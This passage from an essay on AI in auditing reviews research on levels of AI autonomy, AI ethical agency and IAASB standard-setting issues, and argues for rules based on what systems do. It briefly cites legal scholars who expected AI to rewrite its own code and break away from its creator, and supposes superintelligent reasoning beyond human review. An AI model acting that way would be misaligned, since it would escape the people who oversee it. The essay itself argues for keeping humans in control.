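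In *The Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, Munoko, Brown-Liburd and Vasarhelyi classify AI more usefully, by how much of the decision people leave to it. Assisted AI supports a person who makes the decision, for example by transcribing a meeting. Augmented AI shares the decision, for example by recommending which contracts to test. Autonomous AI acts on its own, like a drone that inspects stock in a remote warehouse. None of these needs to be superintelligent, and even a fairly simple program can be autonomous.

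The level also depends on how people behave. Munoko and colleagues point out that if an auditor always accepts a program's recommendation, the program might as well be autonomous. A firm could therefore describe a tool as an assistant in its manual while staff under pressure treat it as the decision-maker. To detect this, a regulator could check how often auditors overrule the tool and whether they were right to.

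Munoko and colleagues suggest that firms log what autonomous systems do and record how staff review the output of other systems. They also suggest that an independent body test and accredit AI products, and that the standard on outside experts be extended to AI, which would require auditors to assess a tool's competence and objectivity much as they would a property valuer's. These are good ideas for existing tools. I am less sure about their suggestion to limit the liability of firms that use certified AI, because it would weaken a firm's reason to check the output and could leave investors with part of the loss.

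In *Artificial intelligence based decision-making in accounting and auditing*, Lehner, Ittonen and colleagues ask whether AI could make ethical decisions by itself. They reviewed 138 articles, most from 2015 to 2020, and used the psychologist James Rest's four-part account of moral behaviour. On this account, if a finance director asks an auditor to overlook a loss until the company's bank has renewed a loan, the auditor has to notice that someone could get hurt, judge that agreeing would be wrong, care more about that than about keeping the client, and then refuse.

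Lehner and colleagues conclude that AI cannot meet these conditions alone because people set its goals, and that it will "always lack true autonomous agency". A review of articles about older systems cannot establish what AI will always lack. But their practical advice does not depend on that claim. They want humans and AI to share accountability while humans keep control, and suggest that each firm set up a committee to examine its AI systems and the decisions made with them. Partners can lose their licence or reputation over a bad decision, which is a good reason to keep them in charge even if a program gives excellent ethical advice.

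### The questions standard-setters already face

The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) lists problems that technology has created for the international standards. One is close to reasoning replicability. The board has to decide whether auditors must always understand how a tool turns inputs into outputs, or whether evaluating the outputs is sometimes enough. The board gives this question high priority because tools that nobody can fully explain are likely to become very common.

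Evaluating the output works well when there is independent evidence. If a program calculates that a client owns 40,000 shares, the auditor can ask the custodian that holds them. Evaluation is much less reliable for a forecast of how many borrowers will default over ten years, because nobody can check the answer before the auditor signs. A sensible rule would therefore require more explanation where outside evidence is weaker.

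This is harder when audit firms buy tools from other companies, because vendors often protect their intellectual property by withholding details of how their products work. According to the IAASB, this particularly affects smaller firms, which buy more of their tools and may avoid using them for fear of regulators' scrutiny. Requiring vendors to share test results with audit firms would help, and it would not require anyone to decide whether the software is a person.

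Another dispute is about what auditors should do when a tool such as a journal-entry detector flags too many entries. Guidance from the IAASB could be read as letting them set the flags aside and test a sample instead. Some regulators object that auditors cannot "unsee" the flags. Auditors also want to know whether they must keep the data they fed into such a tool, and whether they must record every change to its settings or only the final version.

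### The case for planning ahead

Audit standards take years to write. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* on the rule about engagement partners refers to a project proposal from December 2016. The board issued the revised standard four years later, and it applied to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022, according to IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)*. A standard proposed today and developed at the same pace would take effect in December 2032. Other standards go even longer without revision, such as the one on confirming balances with banks and customers, which dates from before 2009.

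A superintelligence would also strain the present rules. The engagement partner has to be involved enough to judge whether the important conclusions are appropriate. If a system's reasoning were far beyond the partner's, the partner's signature might show only that they trusted the system. Clients could use superintelligence too, perhaps to forge records that no human auditor would recognise as false. If standard-setters waited for the first such case before changing the rules, they would be years late.

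Rules written early can assume a change that never happens. Researchers proposed continuous auditing, in which auditors report on events almost as they happen, in the late 1980s, and North American accounting bodies published formal guidance in 1999. In 2025, the IAASB still gave continuous auditing low priority and was waiting to see whether it would be widely adopted. If the board had rebuilt its standards around the idea in 1999, auditors would have spent the next 25 years working around them.

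Imagined AI can differ from real AI in the same way. Some of the legal scholars whom Staszkiewicz and colleagues cite expected AI to rewrite its own code and break away from its creator. Today's audit agents mostly run on fixed models, and a firm can use many copies at once. A law that made "the AI" liable would have to specify whether that meant one copy, all of them or the underlying model. *The Accounting Profession in the Twilight Zone* (Tiron-Tudor, Rodgers and Deliu, 2024) is more hypothetical, using Nietzsche's philosophy to think about accountants in a future of human enhancement. Some of the problems it discusses, such as privacy, already exist without that enhancement.

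Rules can avoid much of this guesswork if they depend on what a system does rather than how intelligent it is. For example, the EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. The right applies equally to a crude scoring formula and a frontier model, so nobody has to decide whether either counts as AGI. This approach does not guarantee a good rule. Lehner and colleagues note that critics have accused the law of regulating both too much and too little.

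An audit rule could work the same way, by requiring more testing, better records and closer review as a system takes more steps without a human check. The requirements would be light for a spreadsheet and heavy for an agent that runs most of an audit. Such a rule would not be enough for a system whose work no human could check. To prepare for that case, standard-setters could agree now on what would make them reopen the rules, such as partners regularly signing off conclusions that neither they nor an independent reviewer can test.
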